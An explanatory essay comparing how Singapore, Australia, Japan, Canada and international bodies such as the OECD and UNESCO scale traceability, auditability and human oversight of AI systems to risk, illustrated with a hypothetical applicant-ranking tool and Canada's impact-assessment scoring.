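# How national AI principles specify traceability, auditability and human oversight in proportion to risk

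## What traceability, auditability and human oversight mean

Governments ask that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be traceable, auditable and subject to human oversight. A traceable system leaves records that let someone later reconstruct what it decided and how. An auditable system is ready for an auditor to examine. Human oversight covers the ways people monitor, approve, correct, override or stop a system. Official texts usually add explainability, the extent to which people can learn how a system works and why it gave a particular output. Most also call for proportionality, which means that how much of each a system needs depends on the risk it poses.

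Singapore, Australia, Japan, Canada, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea all have texts that tie traceability, auditability and human oversight to risk. The texts differ on who rates the risk, what follows from the rating and who has to comply. They share many terms, largely because much of their vocabulary comes from three international documents of 2019 to 2021.

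### The common source, and whom it binds

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) was the earliest of the three. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the Commission appointed, issued a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines' seven principles include human agency and oversight, transparency and accountability. Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it that June. UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed with a longer text on AI ethics, which it says 193 member states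 adopted by acclamation.

The OECD (2024) reported to its council that 46 countries had signed up to its principles by December 2023. Japan referred to them in major government initiatives, the UK's cross-sector principles reflect them, and South Korea built its national strategy on them. The EU's AI Act adopted the OECD's definition of an "AI system", though this is a much smaller step than adopting a duty. The OECD was judging its own influence, partly from what governments told it. Ideas also moved in the other direction. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the first edition of its framework in January 2019, before any of the three. In the foreword to the second edition, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (PDPC, 2020), the minister S Iswaran credits feedback from Singapore's participation in both the EU and the OECD expert groups.

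None of these documents is law. An OECD recommendation carries a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best. UNESCO's members apply theirs "on a voluntary basis", and Singapore's framework is voluntary for companies. Some governments also issue rules that bind only their own departments, as Canada does for automated decisions by federal bodies. A ministry that buys a piece of software then has duties that a bank with the same software does not. A statute such as the EU AI Act can bind the bank as well. The Act's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* describes the expert group's seven principles as non-binding and separates them from the Act's own requirements.

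A company that adopts a voluntary framework must still obey existing law. PDPC warns adopters of this and offers its framework only to help them show that they took reasonable care.

### A system that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for ten posts. It has bought software that scores each applicant out of 100, based on their CV and a short online test, and ranks them. The bottom 300 get a rejection email the same night. A recruiter reads the other 100 applications and decides whom to interview. The company that built the software is the provider, and the employer, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer.

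PDPC describes a real product of roughly this kind, from the vendor pymetrics. The vendor has a client's best employees play a set of assessment games and builds a profile of traits from their results. It checks the profile with the client's personnel department, then measures applicants against it.

### Records, audits and explanations

PDPC considers a model traceable if its decisions, and the datasets and processes behind them, are documented "in an easily understandable way". In the hiring case, documenting the decisions means keeping a file on each applicant that records what the software read, the score, the cut-off, the version of the model and the time the email went out. Most of this can come from a log, the record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs, though a raw log that only an engineer can read seems to fall short of "easily understandable". Documenting the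 datasets and processes means keeping a file on the model that records whose careers it learned from, who labelled those careers as successes and which algorithms the provider used. The employer will probably hold the first file and the provider the second, so an applicant's lawyer who obtains every document the employer has may still lack the file on the model.

In its May 2024 revision, the OECD asks for traceability of the same things (datasets, processes and decisions), but it refers to decisions "made during the AI system lifecycle". That seems wider than PDPC's wording, because it would include choices made by people, such as the employer's choice to cut the list at 100. The OECD also moved traceability under its accountability principle in 2024 and stated its purpose, which is to let people analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. The EU expert group had placed it under transparency,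 beside explainability. The placement matters a little, because a summary can be enough to help people understand a system, but responding to an inquiry requires detailed records. PDPC accordingly suggests storing such data so that nobody can alter it.

The meaning of auditability is less settled. PDPC's main text defines it as a system's readiness for internal or external auditors to assess its algorithms, data and design processes. This is a weak requirement, since a system can be ready for years without being audited. PDPC adds that auditability need not involve publishing trade secrets, and it reserves full audits of an algorithm for cases where a regulator has asked for one. However, an annex to the same document, which compiles principles from other bodies, describes auditability as enabling "interested third parties to probe, understand, and review" an algorithm's behaviour. A trade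 union that wanted to test the hiring software could cite the annex, but not the main text, to support its request.

UNESCO explicitly asks for both auditability and traceability. The OECD principles do not require audits, but the OECD's report *Advancing accountability in AI* lists auditing and certification among the ways to hold people accountable. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, distinguishes who is accountable for an outcome (answerability) from how others can hold them accountable (auditability).

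For explainability, PDPC accepts either an account of how the algorithm arrived at its prediction or a weaker account of how the prediction feeds into the decision. An employer could meet the weaker standard by writing "our software scored your application and we rejected scores below 55", but the applicant would learn almost nothing about why she scored 41. PDPC also recognises that technical detail often doesn't help a lay person understand, and it recommends counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. In its example, a borrower learns that the loan would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. An employer might similarly tell an applicant that she would have passed with one more year of supervisory experience.

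In practice, a system can have one of these properties and lack another. If the ranking model is a large neural network and the employer logs everything, anyone can establish that applicant 212 scored 41 on a given Tuesday, under a given version of the model, from a given CV, but nobody can say which features of the CV produced that score. For such a model, PDPC falls back on checking repeatability, which means that the same input keeps giving the same output. PDPC concedes that this is not the same as an explanation, and a model that passes the check can still be consistently wrong.

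Suppose a model is a weighted sum of five factors, and every rejected applicant receives a clear note of the two that counted most against her. If the provider refuses to let any outsider see the weights or the training data, the system is explainable but not auditable, because no one independent can check that the reasons given are the true ones.

### In the loop, over the loop, out of the loop

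PDPC sorts human oversight into three arrangements. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. For instance, a doctor may use AI to list possible diagnoses but makes the final diagnosis. With a human over the loop (some write "on the loop"), the system acts while a person monitors it and can take over. PDPC illustrates this with satellite navigation, where the driver can change the route during the trip. A self-driving car with a person at the wheel who can take control is a clearer example, because a driver using satellite navigation also picks the route at the start and does all the driving. With a human out of the loop, the system decides and acts and nobody can override the individual decision, as when an online shop recommends products automatically.

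A single product can mix these. In the hiring software, a human is in the loop for the top 100 applicants, whom a recruiter considers one by one. The human is out of the loop for the 300 who get the email, so nobody looks at the applicants the system treats worst.

The employer could change that by having the recruiter approve the list of rejections before the emails go out. Under PDPC's in-the-loop arrangement, the system has to give the person enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weight. A recruiter with only 300 names and a "confirm" button does not have that information. Lawyers and regulators call human involvement meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Even such a reviewer may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should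 prompt doubt.

In the international texts, human oversight also covers more than the review of single cases. According to the EU legislators' summary, the expert group asked that people be able to control and oversee a system appropriately. The OECD calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, that let people override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm. UNESCO extends the term to "inclusive public oversight". A recruiter who reverses one rejection, a manager who permanently switches off the software and a parliamentary committee that investigates its use are all exercising human oversight, so a rule that requires "human oversight" without further detail does not specify which of them is needed.

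### Risk and proportionality

Risk in these texts mainly means the probability and severity of harm. PDPC suggests that organisations choose their level of oversight using a matrix with these two axes, and notes that other factors may matter, including whether the harm is reversible and whether the person affected has any recourse. It is not always obvious whether a harm is reversible. An employer can easily undo a mistaken rejection the next morning, but not three months later, after hiring someone else.

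Risk also depends on scale. PDPC observes that some risks appear only at the level of the group, as when many investors follow one stock-picking algorithm and move the market together. The same can happen in hiring. Suppose a good candidate faces a one in ten chance of wrongful rejection at each of five employers. If the five judge independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If all five run the same model with the same cut-off on the same CV, they all reach the same decision, so the chance is one in ten. A single employer can easily miss this risk because its own error rate is the same in both cases.

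Proportionality means that safeguards increase with risk. A film recommendation needs only a few records and no reviewer, while a medical diagnosis needs much more recording and review. Some governments sort systems in advance and attach heavier duties to those in the top category. The EU calls these systems high-risk, while South Korea and the US government call them high-impact. Other governments rely on an impact assessment, a structured review of whom a system could harm, how badly, and what safeguards apply.

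UNESCO also uses "proportionality" in an older legal sense, which concerns whether to use AI at all. The method must suit a legitimate aim and go no further than the aim requires. An employer with 400 applicants might install every safeguard that its risk level calls for and still have to ask whether two recruiters could have read the CVs in a week. UNESCO also sets something close to a minimum requirement for human involvement. A human should make the final determination where a decision is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or may involve life and death. UNESCO does not settle whether losing a job opening is difficult to reverse.

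### What each party would need to know

A rejected applicant needs to know that software made the decision, which the email may not mention. She also needs a way to contest the result and a plain-language explanation of the main factors behind her score, which is more useful to her than the source code. The OECD principles cover all three needs, though they ask for the factors only "where feasible and useful". UNESCO also calls for a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

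PDPC suggests that the employer ask the provider of its hiring software what data it trained the model on, which variables the model uses and how it weights them, where in the product the algorithm operates, and what the provider did about bias. Without those answers, the employer cannot explain a rejection to the applicant or judge whether the software suits the jobs it is filling.

An auditor needs the records themselves and the ability to run tests on them. One standard test is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which pymetrics applies to its models before release. It requires the selection rate for any protected group to be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. If 200 men and 200 women apply, and 60 men and 40 women make the top 100, the rates are 30% and 20%. The ratio is 0.67, so the software fails. The auditor can calculate this only if the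 records include the applicants' sex. An employer that deleted that field, perhaps to keep the model from using it, has made the check much harder. PDPC cautions against removing such attributes too early because doing so can hide bias.

A regulator has to establish whether the provider or the employer is responsible, and for which part. It would want to see how the employer rated the risk and why, and whether the provider chose and tested the model rigorously enough. PDPC would have the regulator start with the documents and order an audit of the algorithm only if it has reason to doubt them. The regulator also needs to know how many other employers are rejecting people with the same model, which it can't learn from any single employer's files.

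## The view that each organisation should scale its own safeguards

Singapore, Australia and Japan ask organisations to rate the risk of their own AI systems and choose safeguards to match. The guidance is voluntary in all three countries, so an employer that underestimates the risk of its hiring software does not break any AI rule, though it may still break an older law.

One argument for letting each organisation rate its own risk is that the same software can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the Australian government's advice to business, contrasts using ChatGPT to draft marketing emails with using it to assess job applications. It also describes a chatbot that answers simple questions in office hours while a staff member monitors it, and that becomes riskier when it runs around the clock,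 unmonitored, and takes harder questions. A regulator that set one level of safeguards for all chatbots would get at least one of these cases wrong. The company knows which kind it runs, who its customers are and how a bad answer could harm them. PDPC leaves even the definition of harm open, since a wrong diagnosis in a hospital has little in common with a wrong recommendation in a clothing store.

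The other argument for this view is cost. PDPC accepts that it may not be feasible or cost-effective to apply even the most essential technical measures to every algorithm. Organisations have to store and protect detailed records, and an outside audit means showing outsiders commercially sensitive material. If a company has to pay for all this on a system that recommends lunches, it has less to spend on one that screens patients, and people could end up less safe overall.

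Japan's communications and economy ministries argue in their AI Guidelines for Business (総務省・経済産業省, *AI事業者ガイドライン*, 2026) that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed rules of conduct can hold back innovation. They also warn that excessive precautions can block the use of AI, just as a public backlash against its harms can. They count blocked use as a real loss because Japan hopes AI will make up for its shrinking workforce.

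### How Singapore's matrix works

Singapore's PDPC wrote its 2020 framework for organisations that deploy AI at scale. An organisation first decides its commercial aims for the system, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs them against the risks. Its corporate values should guide the weighing, and it should depart from them only knowingly and record why. PDPC also recommends documenting the exercise in an impact assessment and reviewing it periodically, partly because a customer or regulator may later challenge the result.

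The organisation then rates severity and probability each as high or low, which gives a matrix of four cells. In a footnote, PDPC lists two factors in addition to reversibility and recourse: whether the harm is physical or intangible, and whether it is feasible or meaningful for a human to take part.

Feasibility differs from the other factors on that list because it concerns how hard the safeguard would be to operate, while they concern how bad the harm would be. PDPC's examples are high-speed trading and driverless vehicles, where nobody could approve each decision in time. But a driverless vehicle can kill someone, so the severity of the harm is a reason for closer human oversight even where approving each decision is not feasible. For safety-critical systems, PDPC says that a person should be able to take control, with enough information to use it well, and that a safe shutdown should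 be possible where human control is not.

In its one worked example, PDPC matches low severity with a human out of the loop, and it leaves the high-severity cells of its severity and probability matrix blank. An organisation that rates its system "high severity, low probability" has to work out for itself whether a person should approve every decision or only monitor.

PDPC's two-page summary, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, places human oversight on a single line, from human out of the loop where the severity and probability of harm are low, through human over the loop, to human in the loop where both are high. This settles which arrangement to use at the extremes, but not when one factor is high and the other low. If an organisation scores severity from 1 to 100 and multiplies it by probability, a 1% chance of a harm scored at 100 and a 50% chance of a harm scored at 2 both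 come to 1, so they sit at the same point on the line. Yet if the first harm were a missed tumour and the second a bad film recommendation, most people would want a doctor to check for the tumour but would not ask for human review of the recommendation.

### The online shop and Grab

PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically, based on what customers have browsed and bought. The shop's commercial objective is efficiency. It defines harm as a recommendation that does not meet the customer's perceived needs, and it rates the severity as low because the customer still decides whether to buy. The probability of harm could be high or low, depending on how well the system works, but the low severity justifies a human-out-of-the-loop approach either way. The shop then reviews its choice regularly in case the harm or social norms change.

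The result in this example depends almost entirely on how the shop defines harm. If it had defined harm as steering a customer with diabetes towards sweets week after week, the severity would no longer be obviously low, even though the customer would still choose what to buy. PDPC acknowledges that it picked a simple case and suggests that organisations try the method on harder ones.

Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company, uses a model to assign trips to drivers, taking account of the kinds of trip they prefer and where they like to start and end the day. The model makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. If each took ten seconds to review, Grab would need more than 830 people reviewing at all times. Grab also judged that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. It therefore chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach and continuously reviews how the model performs.

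Grab's decision not to have people review each trip seems right for any single trip, but because the potential harm is low, not because the volume is high. A system that made 5,000 dangerous decisions a minute would be just as impossible to review, and that would not make it safe. PDPC does not mention drivers' earnings, which could suffer if the model kept giving one group the worse trips. A reviewer who looked at trips one by one would probably miss that pattern, so monitoring the model's results over time is the better safeguard.

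An organisation can also choose different forms of human oversight for different parts of one product. Suade Labs, which sells software that helps financial firms comply with regulation, keeps a human in the loop for the results because interpreting them takes expert knowledge and a mistake could be costly for the client. It uses a human over the loop for tuning the model, since some clients prefer false alarms to misses and others prefer the opposite.

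### What to explain, record and audit

PDPC has a separate two-part test for technical measures. The organisation identifies the features that have the greatest impact on people, and then asks which measures would do most to build those people's trust. For example, if a hiring product contained a chatbot that books interviews and a model that ranks applicants, the employer would concentrate on the ranking model.

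PDPC considers explainability, regular tuning and robustness (the ability to cope with errors and unexpected input) essential enough to include in deployment to some extent. It treats traceability and auditability as measures for specific features or scenarios, and cites resources as the reason. An explanation can take few resources to produce, especially in the weaker form that PDPC accepts. Records grow with every decision, and audits may require showing trade secrets to outsiders.

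This ranking is less clear-cut than it looks, because explanations depend on records. If an applicant asks in March why the software rejected her in January, the employer needs January's input, score and model version to answer. PDPC recognises that traceability helps with explainability, and its practices for explainability include documenting how the organisation trained and selected its model. So some record-keeping belongs to the basic level, and PDPC probably leaves only the full trail of individual decisions out of that level.

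The trust criterion is also questionable. A friendly explanation may reassure applicants even though the model is still biased, and a log that no applicant reads may reveal the bias.

PDPC gives three factors for deciding how much to record: the probability or severity of harm, how much the system has already been trialled or used, and the regulatory needs of the industry. It does not say whether past use calls for more or fewer records, but presumably a new system needs more than a proven one. The options range from an audit trail of training and decisions to a recorder that captures all incoming data. In a self-driving car, such a recorder would log each time the system took control, failed or asked the driver to take over.

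PDPC gives audits of the algorithm itself the most limited role. It reserves them for a regulator's forensic investigation, though a provider may run one to help a customer respond to the regulator. It notes that an audit takes time and money and that most people may not understand the report. It thinks an account of the decision process works better for individuals. But the regulator needs a reason to ask, and the material it examines first comes largely from the organisation itself.

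### Australia's six practices

Australia came close to a stricter system. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) contained ten voluntary guardrails. The department's *Introduction to the standard* explains that it closely aligned the first nine with mandatory guardrails it was then proposing for high-risk uses, so that businesses could see what a future law might look like. In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended them to developers. White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* calls such an early replacement "somewhat surprising" and suggests that it put the mandatory guardrails in doubt. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the government's National AI Plan then went ahead without AI-specific legislation, although the government is willing to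 revise the plan.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to keep more records than PDPC does. It wants them to document every governance activity and keep a register of every AI system, including AI built into products they buy, such as human resources tools. A longer version for specialists lists what each entry should contain, including the accountable person, the system's limitations, its data sources, its test results and any audit outcomes. However, the register describes systems rather than individual decisions, so it would not show why applicant 212 scored 41.

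Organisations should explain an AI system's outcomes in more detail when those outcomes are more serious, and should choose more interpretable systems wherever they can. Oversight should match both the stakes and the system's autonomy, which could mean automated monitoring at the low end and mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions. People should be able to pause, override, roll back or shut down a system. Each organisation uses its own risk assessment to decide whether a system needs regular audits.

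The centre also makes it harder for an organisation to choose whatever risk rating suits it. It says a tool that prioritises job applicants could do far more harm than software that reorders stock, and warns that a biased shortlisting system could reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone notices. It also provides yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system's output has a legal or significant effect on someone and whether that person would struggle to contest it. An employer can ignore this guidance, but it would have trouble arguing later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

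The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) sets out eight principles, including explainability, contestability and accountability. On the page, last updated on 2 December 2025, the department now writes that the principles "guided" businesses and governments, and that the 2025 guidance "evolves" them.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources marks the 2024 standard as "no longer in use" but puts no such notice on Australia's eight AI ethics principles. The government still describes its current advice for business, the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices*, as aligned with them. Copies of transparency statements kept by ANU Cybernetics show that the National Indigenous Australians Agency still used the principles as its guide in 2026, while the industry department's own statement refers to the new guidance. The Department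 of Finance maps its assurance practices for government AI to all eight principles. The principles therefore seem to survive as a statement of values, mostly inside government, while the six practices have replaced them as working advice for business.

The change affects who can carry out audits. Under the 2019 principles, a system that significantly affects someone's rights should be open to external review, and independent oversight bodies should receive complete information. In the 2025 guidance, the centre asks for an independent review of how the organisation tested its higher-risk systems, but allows the reviewer to be internal.

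### Japan's guidelines and the 2025 Act

In April 2024, the two ministries merged three earlier sets of guidelines into Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The current edition, version 1.2, came out on 31 March 2026. Like PDPC, the ministries define risk by the size and probability of harm and ask businesses to match their precautions to it. The official overview, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), adds that businesses should take account of their own limited resources. That is realistic for small firms, but it also gives a small firm with a dangerous system an excuse for weak safeguards.

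The new edition gives more help with the rating. According to Oh-Ebashi (2026), a Japanese law firm, it encourages businesses to sort their uses of AI into levels such as high, medium and low, and refers them to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems. A Japanese company can therefore use the Act's categories without taking on its legal duties.

The ministries ask developers to document how they collected and labelled data and which algorithms they used. Everyone in the chain should keep relevant documents for a set period, in a form people can consult when needed. The ministries also warn about automation bias, and mention a proposal that a person who approves an AI system's judgement should first work out their own reasons for agreeing. A business that uses AI output to evaluate particular people, such as an employer with a ranked list of applicants, should apply reasonable human judgement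 and answer for the result.

The AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, did not turn any of this into law. According to One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), the Act has 28 articles, of which only Article 7 in effect addresses companies, and no penalties. In December 2025 the government adopted a separate guideline under Article 13 on the proper development and use of AI, which is also non-binding. The business guidelines are older than the Act and supply much of the practical detail that it lacks. One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to conclude that they need not act. Clifford Chance's *Still No Fines, Still No Mandates* (2026) suggests one reason to follow the government's guidelines, since doing so may reduce scrutiny of a company's directors after an incident. The arrangement may not last, because in July 2026 the cabinet committed itself to constant review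 of the Act.

### The company rates itself

The obvious objection is that each organisation rates its own risk and gains from a low rating. An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant will usually fill the post from the other applicants and never learn of the mistake, while the rejected applicant bears the loss. Even an honest employer may rate the harm as low, because it sees so little of it. A low rating also leads to fewer records and less human review, which makes an error in the rating less likely to be found.

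Defenders of voluntary scaling can answer that existing law, among other pressures, pushes organisations to rate their risks accurately. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre lists Australian laws that may already apply, including those on discrimination, negligence, privacy and directors' duties. Unlawful discrimination remains unlawful however an employer rates its software. But most of these laws operate only after harm has occurred, and only if the victim knows about it and can prove it. New privacy provisions on transparency, which cover some automated decisions from 10 December 2026, should help victims find out about the harm. Proving it will still depend on records that an employer may not have kept if it rated its software as low risk.

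Reputation is a weaker check. The Japanese ministries warn that a business may lose opportunities if society judges its efforts inadequate. This pressure works when the people harmed are customers who can see the problem and leave, but a rejected applicant is often not a customer and cannot see how the software treated anyone else. In a 2025 survey that the Australian centre cites, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Some of those who hadn't may run only harmless systems that need few safeguards, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that organisations that agree with ethical principles don't reliably adopt safeguards.

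Procurement has more force than guidance because a contract can bind a supplier. Australia's 2024 standard included advice on writing the guardrails into contracts, and the 2025 guidance advises buyers to ask for proof of proper testing. Governments can use their own purchases in the same way. Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* describes June 2026 rules covering high-risk uses of generative AI in Japanese government systems. But buyers bargain for what they care about. An employer wants software that predicts performance and reduces its risk of being sued, and it has less reason to pay for good explanations to the applicants it rejects.

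### Ranking applicants under Singapore's matrix

The employer with 400 applicants may not need the matrix. PDPC does not intend its framework for organisations that are only updating an off-the-shelf package that now includes AI. If the ranking feature came in an update to the employer's personnel software, the employer could reasonably conclude that the framework did not apply. In Australia, the same feature would belong in the AI register.

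Suppose the employer does apply the framework. The employer's objective is to save recruiters' time, and the harm is rejecting an applicant who deserved an interview. The employer might call the severity low because the applicant can apply elsewhere, but the applicant, who may have been out of work for months, would call it high.

Organisations can also choose how to measure the probability of harm. Suppose 60 of the 400 applicants deserve an interview, and the software puts 45 of them in the top 100 and rejects the other 15. Of the 300 rejections, 15 are wrong, which is 5%. But a deserving applicant has a 15 in 60 chance of being rejected, which is 25%. Both figures are correct, and PDPC does not specify which to use.

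The further factors favour more oversight. The employer can reverse a rejection only until it fills the post, and the applicant has no recourse unless the employer provides it. Human involvement is also feasible, since a recruiter who spent two minutes on each of the 300 rejected applications would finish in ten hours. The employer therefore can't use Grab's argument about volume.

An employer that accepts that harm is both severe and probable would, on PDPC's scale, put a human in the loop for rejections. An employer that insists the severity is low could let the software reject 300 people overnight and claim, with some justification, to have followed the same method as the online shop. PDPC partly addresses this by saying that it considers it reasonable to offer a human review where a fully automated decision may materially affect someone. However, an applicant can use that review only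 if she knows that software rejected her, and PDPC encourages organisations to disclose this but does not require it.

On technical measures, the employer should be able to explain the ranking model and its cut-off, which clearly have the greatest impact. PDPC suggests disclosing as much about AI decisions as about human ones, which is little help here if the employer never used to give rejected applicants a reason. How much to record depends on the same disputed rating of harm, how well tried the software is, and what employment law requires. If the provider has sold the product to fifty other firms, the employer may feel entitled to keep fewer records, although nobody has tested it on these jobs or applicants. The algorithm would be audited only when a regulator asked for it.

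Australia's centre would advise the employer against the low rating, since it uses this kind of tool as its example of greater harm and suggests mandatory human review where stakes are high. Japan's ministries would expect human judgement behind any evaluation of an individual. The employer could reject both pieces of advice without penalty, as long as it broke no other law.

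## The view that a scored questionnaire should set the safeguards

An employer that uses Singapore's matrix can call a wrongful rejection a minor harm and use that one judgement to justify light safeguards. Canada's federal government has tried to take the judgement away from the organisation that gains from it. A department that wants to automate a decision answers a fixed set of questions, and the total score puts the system on one of four levels. The level determines who has to approve the system, whether outside experts review it and whether a person must make the final decision.

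The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments, lays out the rules in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive took effect in April 2019 and has been mandatory for new systems since April 2020. The questionnaire is the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online form that anyone can read and reuse under an open licence.

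The main argument for a scored questionnaire is consistency. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level, even if one is keen on automation and the other is nervous about it. The questions are also public, so a critic can dispute a particular answer, which is easier than disputing a general impression that the risk is low. To lower its system's level, a department has to complete a new assessment with updated information and publish the result, whereas a company in Singapore can change its rating without telling anyone outside the company.

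The levels also have a basis in older law. In the 2023 text of its directive, the Secretariat states that the degree of procedural fairness the law requires depends on the significance of a decision and its impact on people's rights. Canadian officials already owed more care to someone facing deportation than to someone renewing a parking permit, and the questionnaire applies the same principle using numerical scores.

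But two departments with the same system may answer the questionnaire differently, and a formula guarantees the same level only for the same answers.

### Which systems have to be scored

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and it covers software even when it only assists the official who decides. Both hand-written rules and neural networks can count, but a program that only applies an age limit from a regulation does not, because applying the limit takes no judgement. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's own statute. It also excludes national security systems, although the Secretariat encourages departments to comply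 as far as they can when using them.

The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the rules to departments' internal services, including hiring, from April of that year. The scope guide's examples of covered systems now include a résumé-screening tool that selects the best candidates for interview. So if the employer with 400 applicants is a federal department, its ranking software needs a score. A private employer in Ottawa with the same software can use the questionnaire but has no obligations under the directive.

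The most recent amendments date from 24 June 2025. In *Progress on AI in government*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says they aim to increase transparency, strengthen accountability for senior officials and improve testing and monitoring. The Secretariat also added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts to the questionnaire, and kept the previous version available only until the end of 2025.

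### From 106 answers to four levels

The October 2025 version of the Secretariat's questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The data a system uses can add up to 55 points, its impact on people 52, the circumstances of the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. Consultations can earn up to 10 of these mitigation points, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy can earn the other 65.

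A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, meaning 60 or more, deducts 15% from its risk points. Otherwise, its score is its risk points with no deduction. The tool then converts the score to a percentage of 169. In the published bands, up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything higher is Level IV (very high). The bands leave gaps between whole percentages, so the level for a score of 85 points, or 50.3%, depends on how the tool rounds.

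Because the points are added together, a system with severe impact can score lower than one with no recorded impact on anyone. A system with the worst possible scores for impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. A system with no recorded impact could collect up to 109 points from the other four areas, or 64%, which is Level III. Neither system is likely to exist, since software that can seriously harm someone will usually also handle sensitive data about them. Still, a system that could do grave harm needs about 25 points from other areas before the stricter rules apply. PDPC's matrix has blank cells, but it does treat severity as a separate factor.

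### What one point changes for the applicants

Suppose the department's ranking software scores 90 risk points. The figure is only an illustration. If the department has earned 59 mitigation points, it gets no deduction:

90 ÷ 169 = 53%, which is Level III.

If it has earned 60, it deducts 15%:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%, which is Level II.

The exact threshold moves whenever the Secretariat changes the mitigation questions. With a maximum of 77 points, for example, the department would need 62.

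The table compares the two levels using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft that preceded the 2025 amendments. Later guidance cites different section numbers, so the final wording may differ in places.

| Safeguard | 60 mitigation points: Level II | 59 mitigation points: Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone. Staff take part in quality assurance and can override it. | A person must make the final decision and review the system's output for accuracy. |
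| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister responsible for the program | Deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| Training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | Technical aspects as well, repeated regularly |
| Notice | Plain-language notice that the department uses an automated system | The same, plus directions to a published explanation of the system |
| Explanation | A general published account, plus individual reasons after a refusal | The same |
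| Peer review | At least one expert | The same |

The difference in human involvement matters most to the applicants. At Level III, the department can't send the 300 rejection emails until a person has made each decision. At Level II, it can send them the same night, as long as staff check the system's quality and can override it. The threshold for human decisions is the same as in the 2023 directive.

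Yet the two cases hardly differ for the person who scored 41. The software and cut-off are the same, and her rejection is no easier to reverse in one case than in the other. In the draft, the Secretariat describes a Level II decision as having moderate, short-term impacts that are "likely reversible", and a Level III decision as having high impacts that are difficult to reverse. The sixtieth point moves her rejection from Level III to Level II, although the department may have earned that point with a privacy measure that doesn't affect whether the ranking is right.

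The requirements for explanation and peer review stay the same because their thresholds are at other levels. Individual reasons and peer review both start at Level II, and the number of reviewers rises to two at Level IV. The department has to tell the person the principal factors behind the system's output, such as the weights of certain factors, and how officials used that output. This duty applies when a decision denies "a benefit or service" or involves a regulatory action. That wording fits a refused permit better than a failed job application, so a department could argue that it doesn't owe the 300 applicants individual reasons.

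### What the deduction rewards

One defence of the deduction is that a department which has done 80% of what the Secretariat suggests runs a safer system, and that some incentive is better than none. But the incentive works only in narrow ranges. A system with 90 risk points drops from Level III to Level II if its department reaches 60 mitigation points. A system with 110 risk points falls from 65% to 55% and stays at Level III, so its department gets no lighter duties for the same work. Between Levels II and III, the deduction matters only to systems with roughly 86 to 99 risk points. No score improves between 0 and 59 mitigation points, so the formula gives a department at 30 little reason to climb to 50.

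The points are also interchangeable. A department could score nothing for consultations, collect all 65 of the other mitigation points and still pass the threshold. Some of those points are for things it may have to do anyway, such as giving people a way to challenge the decision. A department therefore probably earns some of the points it needs for the deduction just by following the directive.

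Any scheme with levels, like any speed limit, has to draw a line between cases that are much alike. The Canadian line is harder to defend because three or four safeguards change together, and because credit for one kind of safeguard can remove the requirement for another. The Secretariat could keep its levels and still require a human decision wherever the impact answers alone show serious harm that is hard to reverse. The scheme would be less simple, but the department could no longer avoid reviewing its rejections by adding a privacy measure.

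### Duties at every level

Several duties apply whatever the score. A department must document the decisions its system makes and ensure that the data the system uses and produces is traceable. The 2023 amendments added the traceability duty, following a recommendation in the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The department must also test the data and the model for bias before launch and monitor outcomes afterwards. It must consult its lawyers at the concept stage and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

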